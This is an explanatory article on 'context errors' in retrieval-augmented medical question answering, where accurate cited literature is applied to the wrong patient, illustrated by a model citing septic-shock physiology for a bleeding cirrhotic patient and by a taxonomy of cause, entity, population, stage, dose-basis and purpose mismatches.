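# When medical AI applies accurate literature to the wrong patient: context errors in retrieval-based question answering

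## What does a medical question-answering system with retrieval do, and what is a context error?

Medical question-answering systems give written answers to questions that clinicians or patients ask in ordinary language. Current systems rely on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Many systems first search the medical literature, give the model the passages they find, and cite those passages in the answer. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. In medicine, the index usually holds research abstracts from PubMed, the database of the US National Library of Medicine, often with guidelines and textbooks added.

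An answer built this way can be wrong even when every source exists and every quotation is correct, because the retrieved passage may be about a different kind of patient. In the standard example, the system applies text about septic shock to a patient who is bleeding. "Context error" is a working name for this mistake, not an established medical term.

Medicine had good reasons to adopt retrieval. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that a model's knowledge stops with its training data, while guidelines and drug information keep changing. They cite an evaluation in which language models struggled with questions on newly approved drugs. Models also invent references. Clinicians want to see the evidence behind a recommendation before they act on it, and regulatory guidance on decision-support software encourages this.

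Retrieval only partly solves the problem of invented references. Kim and colleagues gave retrieved passages to two models from 2024 and found that 11% of the references from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 35% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched none of the passages. They then searched for a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

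### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a doctor asks whether sotrovimab would lower the risk of death for a covid-19 patient infected with the omicron variant. Sotrovimab is an antibody that binds to the virus's spike protein. The steps below follow the system in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026), which lists all the system's settings. Other systems differ mostly in the numerical settings.

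Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It cuts between paragraphs if it can, otherwise between lines or sentences, and between words only as a last resort. Neighbouring passages share 50 tokens, so a sentence at the boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them. Bal and Puhan's 40,181 source texts became 45,491 passages, so most were short enough to stay in one piece.

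Retrieval systems split longer works into much smaller passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection in which 18 textbooks are split into about 125,800 passages, or some 7,000 per book, averaging 182 tokens each. A passage that short can easily contain a dose without the chapter heading that specifies which patients the dose is for.

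Next, a second program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the doctor's question arrives, the same program turns it into a vector *q*, and the retriever compares *q* with the vector *d* of each passage by their cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

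The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever sorts the passages by this value and keeps the top *k*. Bal and Puhan kept 10, Kim and colleagues 16, and Xiong and colleagues 32.

The retriever's training determines which texts it treats as "similar". Several medical systems use MedCPT, which Jin, Kim and colleagues (*MedCPT*, 2023) trained on 255 million pairs from PubMed's search logs, each consisting of a query and an article that the user then clicked on. One network encodes the query, another encodes the article's title and abstract, and the inner product of the two vectors is the relevance score. Training raises the clicked article's score relative to those of other articles in the same batch. The score therefore roughly estimates how much a person typing that query would want to open the article. It is a good guide to topic,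 but it doesn't measure whether a treatment would work in a particular patient. It can also fail to separate closely related topics. Jin and colleagues note that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7.

Older keyword methods such as BM25 instead rank passages by the words they share with the question. They are good at matching exact drug and gene names but miss synonyms such as "cancer" and "neoplasm", an example from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Some developers combine keyword and vector rankings. Others add a re-ranker, a slower model that scores each passage more precisely by processing it together with the question. In one of Bal and Puhan's set-ups, the vector search supplied 30 candidates and the re-ranker picked the final 10.

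Reports of the sotrovimab trials from 2020 and 2021 would probably rank near the top for the doctor's question, because they match its drug, disease and outcome. The variant is one detail among several, and the doctor may not have typed it.

The system then assembles the prompt, which contains instructions, the numbered passages, and the question, and sends it to the language model. Bal and Puhan's instructions include the line "Base your answer entirely on the retrieved documents below". They also require the model to cite each claim by document number, add nothing of its own, and reply that the evidence is insufficient if the documents do not contain enough information. The answer should use precise but accessible language and include a disclaimer. The instructions do not ask the model to compare the patients in a document with the patient in the question, though a capable model may do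 so anyway.

Finally, the model writes its answer, including the citation numbers. It generates those numbers the same way it generates the words around them, so a number after a sentence is not a record of where the sentence came from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own analysis, which matched citations to passages but did not establish whether the model had used the source it cited.

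### Faithfulness, applicability and the definition of a context error

Developers usually check such answers for faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, gave the score a simple form. A language model splits the answer into short statements, and then decides for each one whether the passages support it. With |*S*| statements in all and |*V*| supported ones, the score is

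*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

so an answer with five statements, four of them supported, scores 0.8. In the second step the model receives the passages and the statements. It does not receive the question, and so the patient cannot affect the verdict.

Tools for measuring faithfulness differ in what they count. The software that Bal and Puhan used gave a faithfulness score of 0.978 to answers written without any passages, because they had no passages to contradict. That score was higher than any of their retrieval methods achieved.

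Applicability is a separate matter: whether the content of a passage holds for the patient or question at hand. The sotrovimab case, which Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Core GRADE 5*, a guide for people who write clinical guidelines, pulls the two apart:

- **Faithful:** "Sotrovimab reduced deaths among patients with covid-19", with a citation to a trial from 2020–21 that found exactly this.
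- **Not applicable:** the patient has omicron, whose altered spike protein the antibody neutralises far less well in the laboratory.

The answer scores a perfect 1 for faithfulness, and a doctor who followed it would give a drug that very probably does not work.

A context error, then, is a use of a source that meets three conditions together:

1. The passage is accurate. Its content is true of the patients and conditions it covers, which together make up its scope.
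2. The answer reports the passage correctly.
3. The answer applies the passage to a patient or question for which that content does not hold.

Each condition in the definition excludes a similar kind of mistake. If the trial itself was wrong, the error is in the source. If the model makes up a finding that no source reports, the error is a confabulation. Kim and colleagues describe a case that comes close to meeting the definition, in which GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg. But the study measured how the body handles the drug and did not address which dose is safest. The answer misreported its source, so it falls outside the definition, although a reader who glanced at the citation would see that the drug and dose match.

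The last condition excludes some cases. There is no context error if the retriever returns an unsuitable passage and the model ignores it, or if the answer mentions the early trials but adds that they predate omicron, since it then does not apply them to this patient. The condition also requires that the evidence "does not hold" for the patient. It is not enough that the evidence comes from different patients, because evidence from one group often does apply to another, though when it is fair to extrapolate is a separate question.

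A response can contain a context error even when its final answer is correct. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach the correct answer through reasoning that drifts away from the patient's case or cites irrelevant evidence. A test that grades only the final answer gives such a response full credit.

### How medicine asks whether a study fits a patient

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. In evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground clinical decisions explicitly in research, doctors usually use a scheme called PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). Richardson, Wilson and colleagues set out the four parts for practising doctors in *The Well-built Clinical Question* (1995). In one of their examples, a 19-year-old woman has acute sinusitis, and a doctor has heard that a shorter course of antibiotics might be enough.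 The well-built question is whether, in adults with acute maxillary sinusitis (population), three days of a named antibiotic (intervention) cure as many people as ten days (comparison), with fewer side effects and lower costs (outcome).

A study also has a PICO, which can be compared with the doctor's. Guyatt and colleagues call the doctor's version the target PICO and any mismatch between it and the best available studies "indirectness". For sotrovimab, the drug and outcome match, but the population differs because the virus had changed. The World Health Organization's guideline panel had no trials from the omicron period. It concluded from the laboratory results that the old trials had become very indirect evidence, and it strongly recommended against the drug.

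Most mismatches are harmless. Guyatt and colleagues stress that differences in age, ethnic background or other illnesses seldom change a treatment's relative effect, and typically give no reason to trust the evidence less. PICO can show where a study and a patient differ, but deciding whether the difference matters takes medical judgement. That judgement often depends on knowledge of mechanisms that the passage doesn't contain, as with the spike protein.

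Zhang and colleagues turned this tradition into a marking scheme for language models. Its five steps are to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the result. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, scored 94.7 out of 100 for asking and 46.2 for applying. The low score for applying shouldn't be attributed to that step alone, because the model had already dropped to 52.7 for acquiring evidence.

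### The test collections

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from a handful of question sets, which differ in how much of a patient they contain.

The best known question set is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. It consists of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, 12,723 of them in English. Many present a vignette, a short invented case. For example, a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure takes three named drugs and has a certain heart murmur, and the candidate must pick the most likely cause. The best method in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. MedBullets has 308 questions of the same type for the later stages of the US licensing exam, each with an expert's explanation.

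PubMedQA tests how well a system interprets research. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes it as a set of 1,000 expert-labelled questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Each question comes with a PubMed abstract, so the evidence is already matched to the question. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts from 500 of these questions and made the system search for evidence itself. Retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy on these questions from 39.6% to 70.6%. On MedQA, the same set-up made little difference, with accuracy of 82.8% compared with 84.0% without retrieval. This contrast makes sense because PubMed contains literature closely related to the research questions, while helpful passages for MedQA's exam vignettes may be hard to find, as Xiong and colleagues suggest.

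Published cases resemble clinical practice more closely. Kim and colleagues used 1,278 diagnostic puzzles from eight specialties, published as Clinical Challenges in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. They also used 201 real patient questions from K-QA, which draws on conversations between patients and physicians on an online consultation platform. A physician wrote each answer, and annotators marked the facts that an adequate answer must contain.

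Tests in working clinics are still rare. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies published since 2024, found that 140 evaluated their systems only offline and two were prospective clinical studies.

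## How does a passage on septic shock lead to a wrong answer about a bleeding patient?

In *RARE*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a MedQA question about a bleeding patient to four versions of the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They printed what each version wrote, so readers can follow the septic shock example almost line by line. All four versions worked with passages from a large collection of medical texts. Three chose the same wrong answer, and one of those three supported it with accurate quotations about septic shock.

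### The patient and the question

The patient is a 52-year-old man who drinks heavily and is vomiting blood. His blood pressure is 85/59 mmHg and his heart beats 122 times a minute. His abdomen is distended, and he has spider angiomata, small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin. The candidate must choose which of these is most likely lower in him than in a healthy adult:

- **A.** Systemic vascular resistance (SVR), the resistance that the body's blood vessels offer to the flow of blood
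- **B.** Fractional tissue oxygen extraction, the share of the blood's oxygen that the tissues take up
- **C.** Carotid baroreceptor firing, the signals from pressure sensors in the arteries of the neck
- **D.** Cardiac inotropy, the force with which the heart muscle contracts

The correct answer is C.

The heavy drinking, swollen abdomen and spider angiomata together suggest cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. A scarred liver obstructs the blood draining from the gut, so pressure builds up and veins in the gullet and stomach swell into varices. EMS World, a magazine for ambulance staff, explains that when a varix bursts, the patient may vomit blood and go rapidly into shock. *IPLab:Lab 12:Alcoholic Cirrhosis*, in the online pathology collection PEIR, describes a very similar patient, a 56-year-old who drank about a pint of whiskey a day, had the same swollen abdomen and skin marks, and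 bled massively from a burst varix two days after admission.

Shock means that the circulation no longer supplies the tissues with enough oxygen. In hypovolaemic shock, the vessels contain too little blood or fluid, in this case because of the bleeding. In septic shock, the body's reaction to an infection widens the vessels. Under the usual clinical definition, which *Fluids in sepsis* sets out, a patient in septic shock needs vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels) to keep the mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg or above despite adequate fluids, and has more than 2 mmol of lactate per litre of blood. The printed question has no information on either criterion and mentions no fever or infection.

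Septic shock is still an understandable first guess. OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, lists vomiting and a fast pulse with low blood pressure among the signs that fit it, but notes that they are not very specific. Sepsis is also the most common cause of shock in intensive care, accounting for about 62% of cases, compared with 16% for hypovolaemia, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference work. But these figures cover all intensive care patients with shock, and few of them arrive vomiting blood.

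Without the patient's history, vital signs are a weak guide. In *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients*, Aguiló Piña, Subirats and colleagues (2026) trained statistical classifiers, not language models, on the vital signs, laboratory values, age and sex of patients in a Boston hospital. The classifiers recognised up to 76% of septic shock cases but only 21% to 34% of hypovolaemic ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the data, since the hypovolaemic group included some patients without a recorded diagnosis of shock, and others may already have responded to fluids. One of the best classifiers classified nearly half of the group as not in shock. Unlike the classifiers, a doctor facing the man in the MedQA question knows that he is vomiting blood.

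### One blood pressure, two opposite resistances

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how much resistance the vessels offer. A low pressure can therefore come from a low output or from a low resistance, and the pressure reading alone doesn't tell a doctor which. The usual formula for the resistance is

SVR = 80 × (mean arterial pressure − central venous pressure) / cardiac output

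with pressures in mmHg and output in litres per minute. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins just before the heart. The factor 80 converts the result into the customary unit, dyn·s/cm⁵, for which Skyscape's *Systemic Vascular Resistance* gives a normal range of 900 to 1,300.

The mean arterial pressure is roughly the lower reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings. For this patient that is 59 + 26/3, or about 68 mmHg. The question gives neither his output nor his venous pressure, so the values below are illustrative ones, typical of each kind of shock:

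- **Septic shock**, output 8, venous pressure 5: 80 × (68 − 5) / 8 = 630
- **Blood loss**, output 3, venous pressure 2: 80 × (68 − 2) / 3 = 1,760

Both patients would have a cuff blood pressure of 85/59, but vascular resistance is well below normal in septic shock and well above normal in the bleeding patient.

The body produces the high resistance through a reflex that starts with the baroreceptors. These sensors in the walls of the carotid arteries fire faster when pressure stretches the walls, and their signals inhibit the sympathetic nerves. When a patient bleeds, blood pressure falls, the baroreceptors fire less, and the sympathetic nerves become more active. These nerves narrow the vessels of the skin, muscles and gut, and make the heart beat faster and harder. Because less blood reaches the tissues each minute, they take a larger share of its oxygen, and the blood that returns to the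 heart carries less oxygen.

In septic shock the same reflex is less effective. The inflammation releases substances such as nitric oxide, which relax the muscle in the vessel walls, and the vessels respond poorly to the body's signals to narrow. Doctors call this state vasoplegia. *Definitions and pathophysiology of vasoplegic shock* (Lambden, Creagh-Brown and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an abnormally low SVR that produces low blood pressure although the heart's output is normal or raised.

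The table applies this physiology to the four options. It is based on StatPearls and reference pages from the medical publisher Skyscape, including *Physiologic Characteristics of Forms of Shock*.

| Option | After blood loss | In typical septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| A. Systemic vascular resistance | higher | lower |
| B. Oxygen extraction | higher | lower |
| C. Baroreceptor firing | lower | lower |
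| D. Force of contraction | higher | often lower |

Baroreceptor firing is lower in both columns because it falls with blood pressure, whatever the cause. In a bleeding patient it is the only option that is lower, so the question has one right answer. If the patient were septic, all four options could be lower and the question would make little sense, which might prompt an alert candidate to reconsider the diagnosis.

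Real patients can depart from these typical patterns. Skyscape's table also includes a "hypodynamic" form of septic shock, with low output and high resistance, much as after bleeding, so a sentence about low resistance in septic shock doesn't apply to every septic patient. *Vasoplegia treatments* reports that most of the mechanisms behind vasoplegia, including nitric oxide, also operate in shock from blood loss, so a sentence about nitric oxide in septic shock may also apply to a bleeding patient.

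Whether shock comes from bleeding or infection changes what a doctor does first. For bleeding, the main treatment in StatPearls is to control the source, with fluids given only until blood for transfusion arrives. For septic shock, the doctor looks for an infection and adds vasopressors if fluids are not enough. Looking for or treating an infection that the man doesn't have delays control of his bleeding.

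### Four answers from one small model

The first version was plain RAG, the ordinary model with retrieved passages. Its answer starts sensibly with the patient's drinking, vomiting, low blood pressure and fast pulse. It then cites the retrieved documents to say that systemic vascular resistance (SVR) falls in septic shock because inflammatory mediators widen the blood vessels, and concludes that the patient's presentation fits sepsis. The printed text includes no finding that points to infection. To support its final choice, A, the model argues that septic shock is a common cause of shock in liver disease, but this claim is about a group of patients and leaves out the blood this patient is vomiting.

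The model is also inconsistent about sepsis within the same output. It rejects option B because the body extracts more oxygen in shock. That is true of a bleeding patient, but in typical septic shock the blood returning to the heart contains more oxygen than normal. So the model used the physiology of sepsis for one option and something closer to the physiology of bleeding for option B.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the second version on worked answers written without passages, then gave it passages for the test. Its reasoning is shorter, and it diagnoses distributive shock, the broader class that includes septic shock, in which vessels lose their tone. It cites "vasodilation signs" as evidence, but the only widened vessels in the printed question are the spider angiomata, which the output itself links to chronic liver disease. It also chooses A.

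The third version used RAFT, a training method that teaches a model to quote from the retrieved passages in its answer. Its output begins with the diagnosis that the patient is showing signs of septic shock. Three quotations about septic shock follow, none of which concerns this man.

The first is that a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is enough to supply the organs in septic shock. This is a treatment target, and the patient already meets it with a mean pressure of about 68. It doesn't help determine which option is lower.

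The answer depends on the second sentence: in hyperdynamic septic shock, the pulse is fast, the cardiac output normal or high, and the SVR reduced. This is standard textbook knowledge, and the opening words limit it to hyperdynamic septic shock. Skyscape lists the same combination, low resistance with a normal or raised output, as what distinguishes septic shock from hypovolaemic shock. The model took a fact that doctors use to tell the two conditions apart and applied it to a patient with hypovolaemic shock.

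The third quotation reads "NO and peroxynitrite are mainly responsible for vasoplegia and vascular hyporeactivity", where NO is nitric oxide. This is a word-for-word match with the opening of a sentence in the abstract of *Mechanisms of Vascular Hyporesponsiveness in Septic Shock*, by Kimmoun, Ducrocq and Levy. The article's title and statement of purpose limit its scope to septic shock, but the quoted words don't mention the condition.

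RAFT's answer is the clearest context error of the three. The second quotation is accurate and correctly reported, but it very probably doesn't apply to this patient. Plain RAG's answer is nearly as clear an example, though it paraphrases the quotation. The fine-tuned version's answer is harder to classify. Its statements about distributive shock are true, but no passage is cited for them in the printed text, and they may come from the model's training.

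The fourth version was trained with RARE, the researchers' own method, on a larger model's worked solutions that use retrieved passages. It starts from the bleeding in the upper gut, suspects cirrhosis, and concludes that the shock is probably hypovolaemic. It then turns to a passage that it attributes to Harrison's, a standard textbook of internal medicine, and notes that the low resistance described there belongs to the hyperdynamic phase of septic shock. It adds "But this is septic, not hypovolemic", and so checks whether the passage applies to this patient, which the other three outputs do not do.

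The remark did not settle the matter, however. The model had already argued that cirrhosis lowers SVR, so a bleeding patient with cirrhosis might still have a lower SVR than a healthy person. In its example, bleeding raises SVR from 1,200 to 1,800 in a healthy adult and from 800 to 1,200 in a patient with cirrhosis. The model took this as support for option A. But the question compares the patient with a healthy adult, whose SVR before bleeding is also 1,200 in this example, so the figures don't show a decrease.

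Next the model wrote that it was confused and went back to a text it called "Physiology, Systemic Vascular Resistance", which matches the title of an article in StatPearls. It took from this text the key contrast, that resistance falls in septic shock and rises in hypovolaemic shock. It then dropped option A, reasoned that the baroreceptors fire less because the pressure is low, and answered C. It never refuted its argument about cirrhosis. Wang and colleagues present this change as an "aha moment" of self-correction, and the model does reach the right answer, but less directly than that phrase suggests.

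All four versions probably received the same passages, though Wang and colleagues do not print them. If so, the three that failed also had a correct account of blood loss, and better searching alone would not have corrected their answers.

### Quotations that follow a diagnosis

Wang and colleagues call RAFT's mistake a "Texas sharpshooter fallacy", after a joke about a marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes. In their reading, the model started from a diagnosis of septic shock and then selected literature to fit. The quotations make the answer look well supported, but the diagnosis was the doubtful step, and a passage about septic shock in general cannot show that this man has it.

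The diagnosis comes before any quotation in the printed output, which fits that reading. But the RAFT instructions required several quotations in a fixed format, so a model with nothing suitable to quote would probably have quoted something anyway. The retrieved passages were also in the prompt before the model began its answer, so they may have led to the diagnosis of septic shock, which then influenced the choice of quotations. One printed output is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

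The instructions for all four versions also asked for one of the four letters, and the instructions for three of them explicitly required a definite answer. Bal and Puhan's system allows the reply that the documents contain too little information, but none of these versions did.

### Other explanations for the wrong answers

Part of the failure comes from an error unrelated to septic shock. The outputs of plain RAG and the fine-tuned version both state that baroreceptors fire more when blood pressure drops, when in fact they fire less. Neither output cites a passage for this claim, which led both versions to reject the correct option, C. Correcting the reflex alone would have made C lower even under a diagnosis of sepsis, but the model would still have had to choose between C and A. If only the diagnosis had been corrected, all four options would have appeared raised, leaving no answer to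 pick. These two versions therefore needed to avoid both errors to reach C by sound reasoning. RAFT's printed answer doesn't discuss baroreceptors, so more of its error is due to the misapplied passage.

The patient's liver disease also makes option A more tempting. Merck Manuals' *Systemic Abnormalities in Liver Disease* says that advanced cirrhosis widens the blood vessels of the gut, and that patients develop high cardiac output and low blood pressure. The man's vascular resistance was therefore probably low before he began to bleed. In people with chronic liver disease, blood vessels also narrow less strongly when blood pressure is at risk of falling.

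By the formula, at a mean pressure of 68 and a venous pressure of 2, his resistance is below the normal range only if his heart still pumps more than about 5.9 litres a minute (80 × 66 / 900 ≈ 5.9), and above the range only if it pumps less than about 4.1. A healthy adult at rest pumps around 5. A patient with cirrhosis may start well above that, but a severe bleed lowers the output. His bleed does seem severe, because his numbers come very close to the worst of the four classes of blood loss that StatPearls lists. That class is a loss of more than 40% of the blood volume, and it goes with an upper pressure under 90, a pulse over 120 and a gap of 25 or less between the two pressure readings. His gap is 26. His resistance is therefore more likely to be normal or high, but it could be low, whereas the low baroreceptor firing follows directly from the pressure. A model could thus have picked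 A for a defensible reason, but the three that picked it gave a different one.

RAFT's output mentions an altered mental state and RARE's mentions black, tarry vomit, but neither detail is in the printed question. Either the models invented them or, more likely, Wang and colleagues shortened the question for the page. A longer version might contain details that make sepsis more or less plausible.

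Wang and colleagues also chose this single example to illustrate their own method, and it shows that method succeeding where its rivals fail. Across all of MedQA, their method was correct on 84.1% of questions, only slightly more than the fine-tuned version's 83.0%. The models generated answers with a fairly high level of randomness, so a second run on the same question could have come out differently.

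Most importantly, the case doesn't show whether the passages misled the model or whether it would have diagnosed septic shock without them, because Wang and colleagues print no closed-book answer to this question. Across MedQA, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.4% of questions correctly without passages and 73.5% with them. Retrieval therefore helped on balance, but the model also missed nearly four questions in ten when it had no passages to mislead it. Finding out what happened with this patient would require asking the same model the question many times without passages, with passages on septic shock, and with passages on blood loss, and counting how often it chose A in each condition.

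## What kinds of context error are there, and when is it fair to extrapolate?

The table sorts context errors into six types. Mistaking one kind of shock for another is an error of cause. The other five types occur when a passage concerns a different drug (entity), group of patients (population), stage of the illness (stage), way of stating a dose (dose basis) or question (purpose). This working classification roughly follows PICO. Cause, population and stage fall under population, entity and dose basis under intervention, and purpose mostly under comparison and outcome.

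| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Question that detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | The passage concerns another cause of the same syndrome | Septic shock text for a bleeding patient | What is causing the problem in this patient, and in the passage? |
| Wrong entity | The passage concerns another drug, disease, gene or procedure | A trial of one antibody cited for another | Is this exactly the drug or disease in the question? |
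| Wrong population | The passage covers people who differ from the patient in a way that matters | An adult finding applied to a child or a pregnant woman | Whom did the researchers study? |
| Wrong stage, severity or setting | The disease is right, but the passage covers another phase, degree or place of care | Advice for chronic inflammation given for an acute attack | How advanced and how severe is the illness, and where is the treatment taking place? |
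| Wrong dose basis | The answer confuses a fixed dose with a dose per kilogram, or one product's limit with another's | 400 mg of ibuprofen for a small child | Per what: dose, day, kilogram or product? |
| Wrong purpose | The study answered a different question | A dose used in a drug-absorption study offered as the safest dose | What did the study measure, and against what? |

### Examples from real systems and real trials

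Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, report errors of cause and of stage. Their system searched records of online conversations between Chinese patients and doctors. They read the 5% of its answers that shared the least wording with the real doctor's reply. For patients with prostate pain when urinating, the search often returned texts on benign enlargement of the prostate instead of prostatitis. They describe prostatitis as an infection that needs antibiotics, whereas enlargement is a slow structural change.

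The error of stage occurred in an answer about how to treat orchitis, an inflammation of the testicle. The system had retrieved texts on both the acute and the chronic form, and its answer mixed antibiotics for the acute form with long-term rehabilitation for the chronic one. The printed question doesn't mention a stage, so an answer could properly have covered both if it had made clear which advice applied to which form. Muhetaer and colleagues show that these errors happen but not how often, because they give no counts and low overlap with a doctor's wording is a crude way to find clinical mistakes.

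Severity matters in the same way. In reply to another of their questions, the doctor wrote that kidney stones smaller than 0.4 cm can pass without treatment, while stones larger than 0.6 cm need shock waves or removal through an endoscope. A passage that correctly recommends waiting for a small stone to pass is therefore bad advice for a patient with a large one.

Errors of entity range from obvious to hard to notice. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Kim and colleagues' retriever returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer. Few readers would miss that error, but it would be much harder to notice if an answer about sotrovimab cited a trial of casirivimab with imdevimab, because both treatments are antibodies against the same spike protein and both reduced deaths in the early covid-19 trials.

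The population can even be the wrong species. *DiscoVerse* (2025) describes a question-answering system for drug development. One statement in its table of graded statements gives a drug's "first-in-human" dose as 100 mg/kg, administered to cynomolgus monkeys, and the evaluators marked it false. If the monkeys did receive that dose, the figure is accurate and the only error is calling it "first-in-human".

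Doses cause trouble even when the drug and the disease match. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, studied systems that check medical claims against retrieved passages. One of their examples is the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, where the retrieved passage gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. Comparing the two takes a weight:

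- **Adult of 70 kg:** 5 × 70 to 10 × 70 = 350 to 700 mg, so 400 mg falls inside the range.
- **Child of 15 kg:** 5 × 15 to 10 × 15 = 75 to 150 mg, so 400 mg is more than two and a half times the upper end.

The fixed dose agrees with the weight-based one only between 40 and 80 kg. The reverse mistake is to apply the weight-based dose to an adult. At 10 mg/kg, a 90 kg adult would take 900 mg, but the label rules for Advil, a US brand of ibuprofen, start at 200 mg and allow 400 mg if that doesn't work, with at most 1,200 mg in 24 hours. These rules appear in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about over-the-counter painkillers. The adult claim also depends on the setting, because four doses of 400 mg a day come to 1,600 mg, which is over the limit for someone treating themselves without a doctor.

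Errors of purpose are probably the hardest to spot, since the drug, the disease and the patient may all be right. Suppose a patient asks how much a colonoscopy would lower the risk of bowel cancer. A trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, which Guyatt and colleagues discuss, found an 18% lower risk among people invited to be screened, but many of them never came (in Poland, only a third did). An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% lower risk for people who actually had the examination, though this estimate is more prone to bias. The 18% figure is the right one for a health ministry planning a screening programme, but it is very likely too low for the patient who asked.

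### Neighbouring errors

Several other mistakes look similar on the page but need different remedies.

In a confabulation, there is no source to misapply. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) had language models use patients' hospital records to answer questions. In one case, the model correctly identified the patient's cirrhosis but added two plausible complications that the record did not support.

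In a misreading, the answer distorts a real source. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) includes an answer that described a significant risk of heart damage from a cancer treatment. The original sources found no statistically significant increase among patients overall and attributed the bad outcomes to other factors.

Some context errors come from missing evidence. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a model's early guess of parvovirus steered the search towards that infection, and the system never retrieved the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A system can also omit evidence it has retrieved. One of Jonker and colleagues' answers left out the main note on treating a blood clot and discussed alcohol and the blood thinner Coumadin instead.

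Using outdated evidence is sometimes a context error. If a finding still holds for the patients it described but today's patients differ, as with sotrovimab and omicron, applying it to today's patients is a context error. If later research has overturned the finding for the original patients, the source itself is now wrong. Checking for either problem requires the source's publication date. Huang and colleagues could not grade passages for timeliness because their collection did not record when each one was published.

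Conflict between studies is harder to separate, because sources that seem to disagree may simply have different scopes. In an example from *SAFE* (2025), a paper on tracing generated sentences to their sources, ChatGPT told a user of Ben-u-ron, a brand of paracetamol, not to exceed 4,000 mg in 24 hours. The researchers looked up the limit and found four different ones:

- 2,000 mg
- 3,000 mg for people over 50 kg
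- 4,000 mg
- 4,000 mg or 60 mg per kilogram, whichever is lower

For someone weighing 55 kg, the last rule gives 3,300 mg. US websites tended to give the higher figures, and the researchers put the limit for this brand at 3,000 mg. So part of the apparent conflict comes from sources covering different countries, products and body weights. Sources truly conflict only if they disagree about the same product and patient.

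### A decision sequence, and two borderline answers

The following steps sort a doubtful citation:

1. Is there a source behind the claim? If not, it is a confabulation.
2. Does the answer report the source correctly, with its qualifications? If not, it is a misreading.
3. Is the source right about its own patients, as far as anyone now knows? If not, the source is faulty or outdated.
4. Do the source and the question differ in cause, entity, population, stage, dose basis or purpose? If not, the passage applies.
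5. Does the difference change the conclusion? If it does, the answer contains a context error. If it doesn't, the passage applies. If nobody knows, the answer is extrapolating, and has to do so openly.

Missing evidence and conflict don't appear in the list, because they concern what else the system could have found or cited. A reader has to check for them separately.

GPT-4o's claim in the opening section that 400 mg is the safest single dose of ibuprofen has a source, so it passes step 1, but it fails step 2 as a misreading. If the model had instead written that volunteers in a study took 400 mg, and that 400 mg is therefore the safest dose, it would have reported the study correctly. The answer would then have reached step 5 and failed there as an error of purpose, though the advice would be equally bad. Anyone who counts context errors therefore has to decide beforehand how to classify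 a claim that doesn't clearly separate what the source found from what the model inferred from it.

The other case comes from *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which presents a model that screens medical answers for risks. An answer recommended a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) and cited the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care. The patient's LDL cholesterol was 195 mg/dL, but the panel's recommendation excludes people above 190. If the answer reported the recommendation accurately, it passes the first three steps, and the mismatch between the patient and the recommendation's population appears at step 4.

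The citation in step 5 is a less obvious context error. The answer presented the recommendation as if it covered the patient, but the recommendation stops at 190. The answer could reasonably have admitted this limit and argued that a drug which helps at 185 probably still helps at 195. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* also points out that the treatment may well be right. The answer should therefore have looked for guidance on people with very high cholesterol, rather than advising against the statin.

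### How GRADE rates indirect evidence

Doctors often treat patients whom trials excluded, such as children, pregnant women or people with failing kidneys. Someone has to judge how far the trial results apply to these patients.

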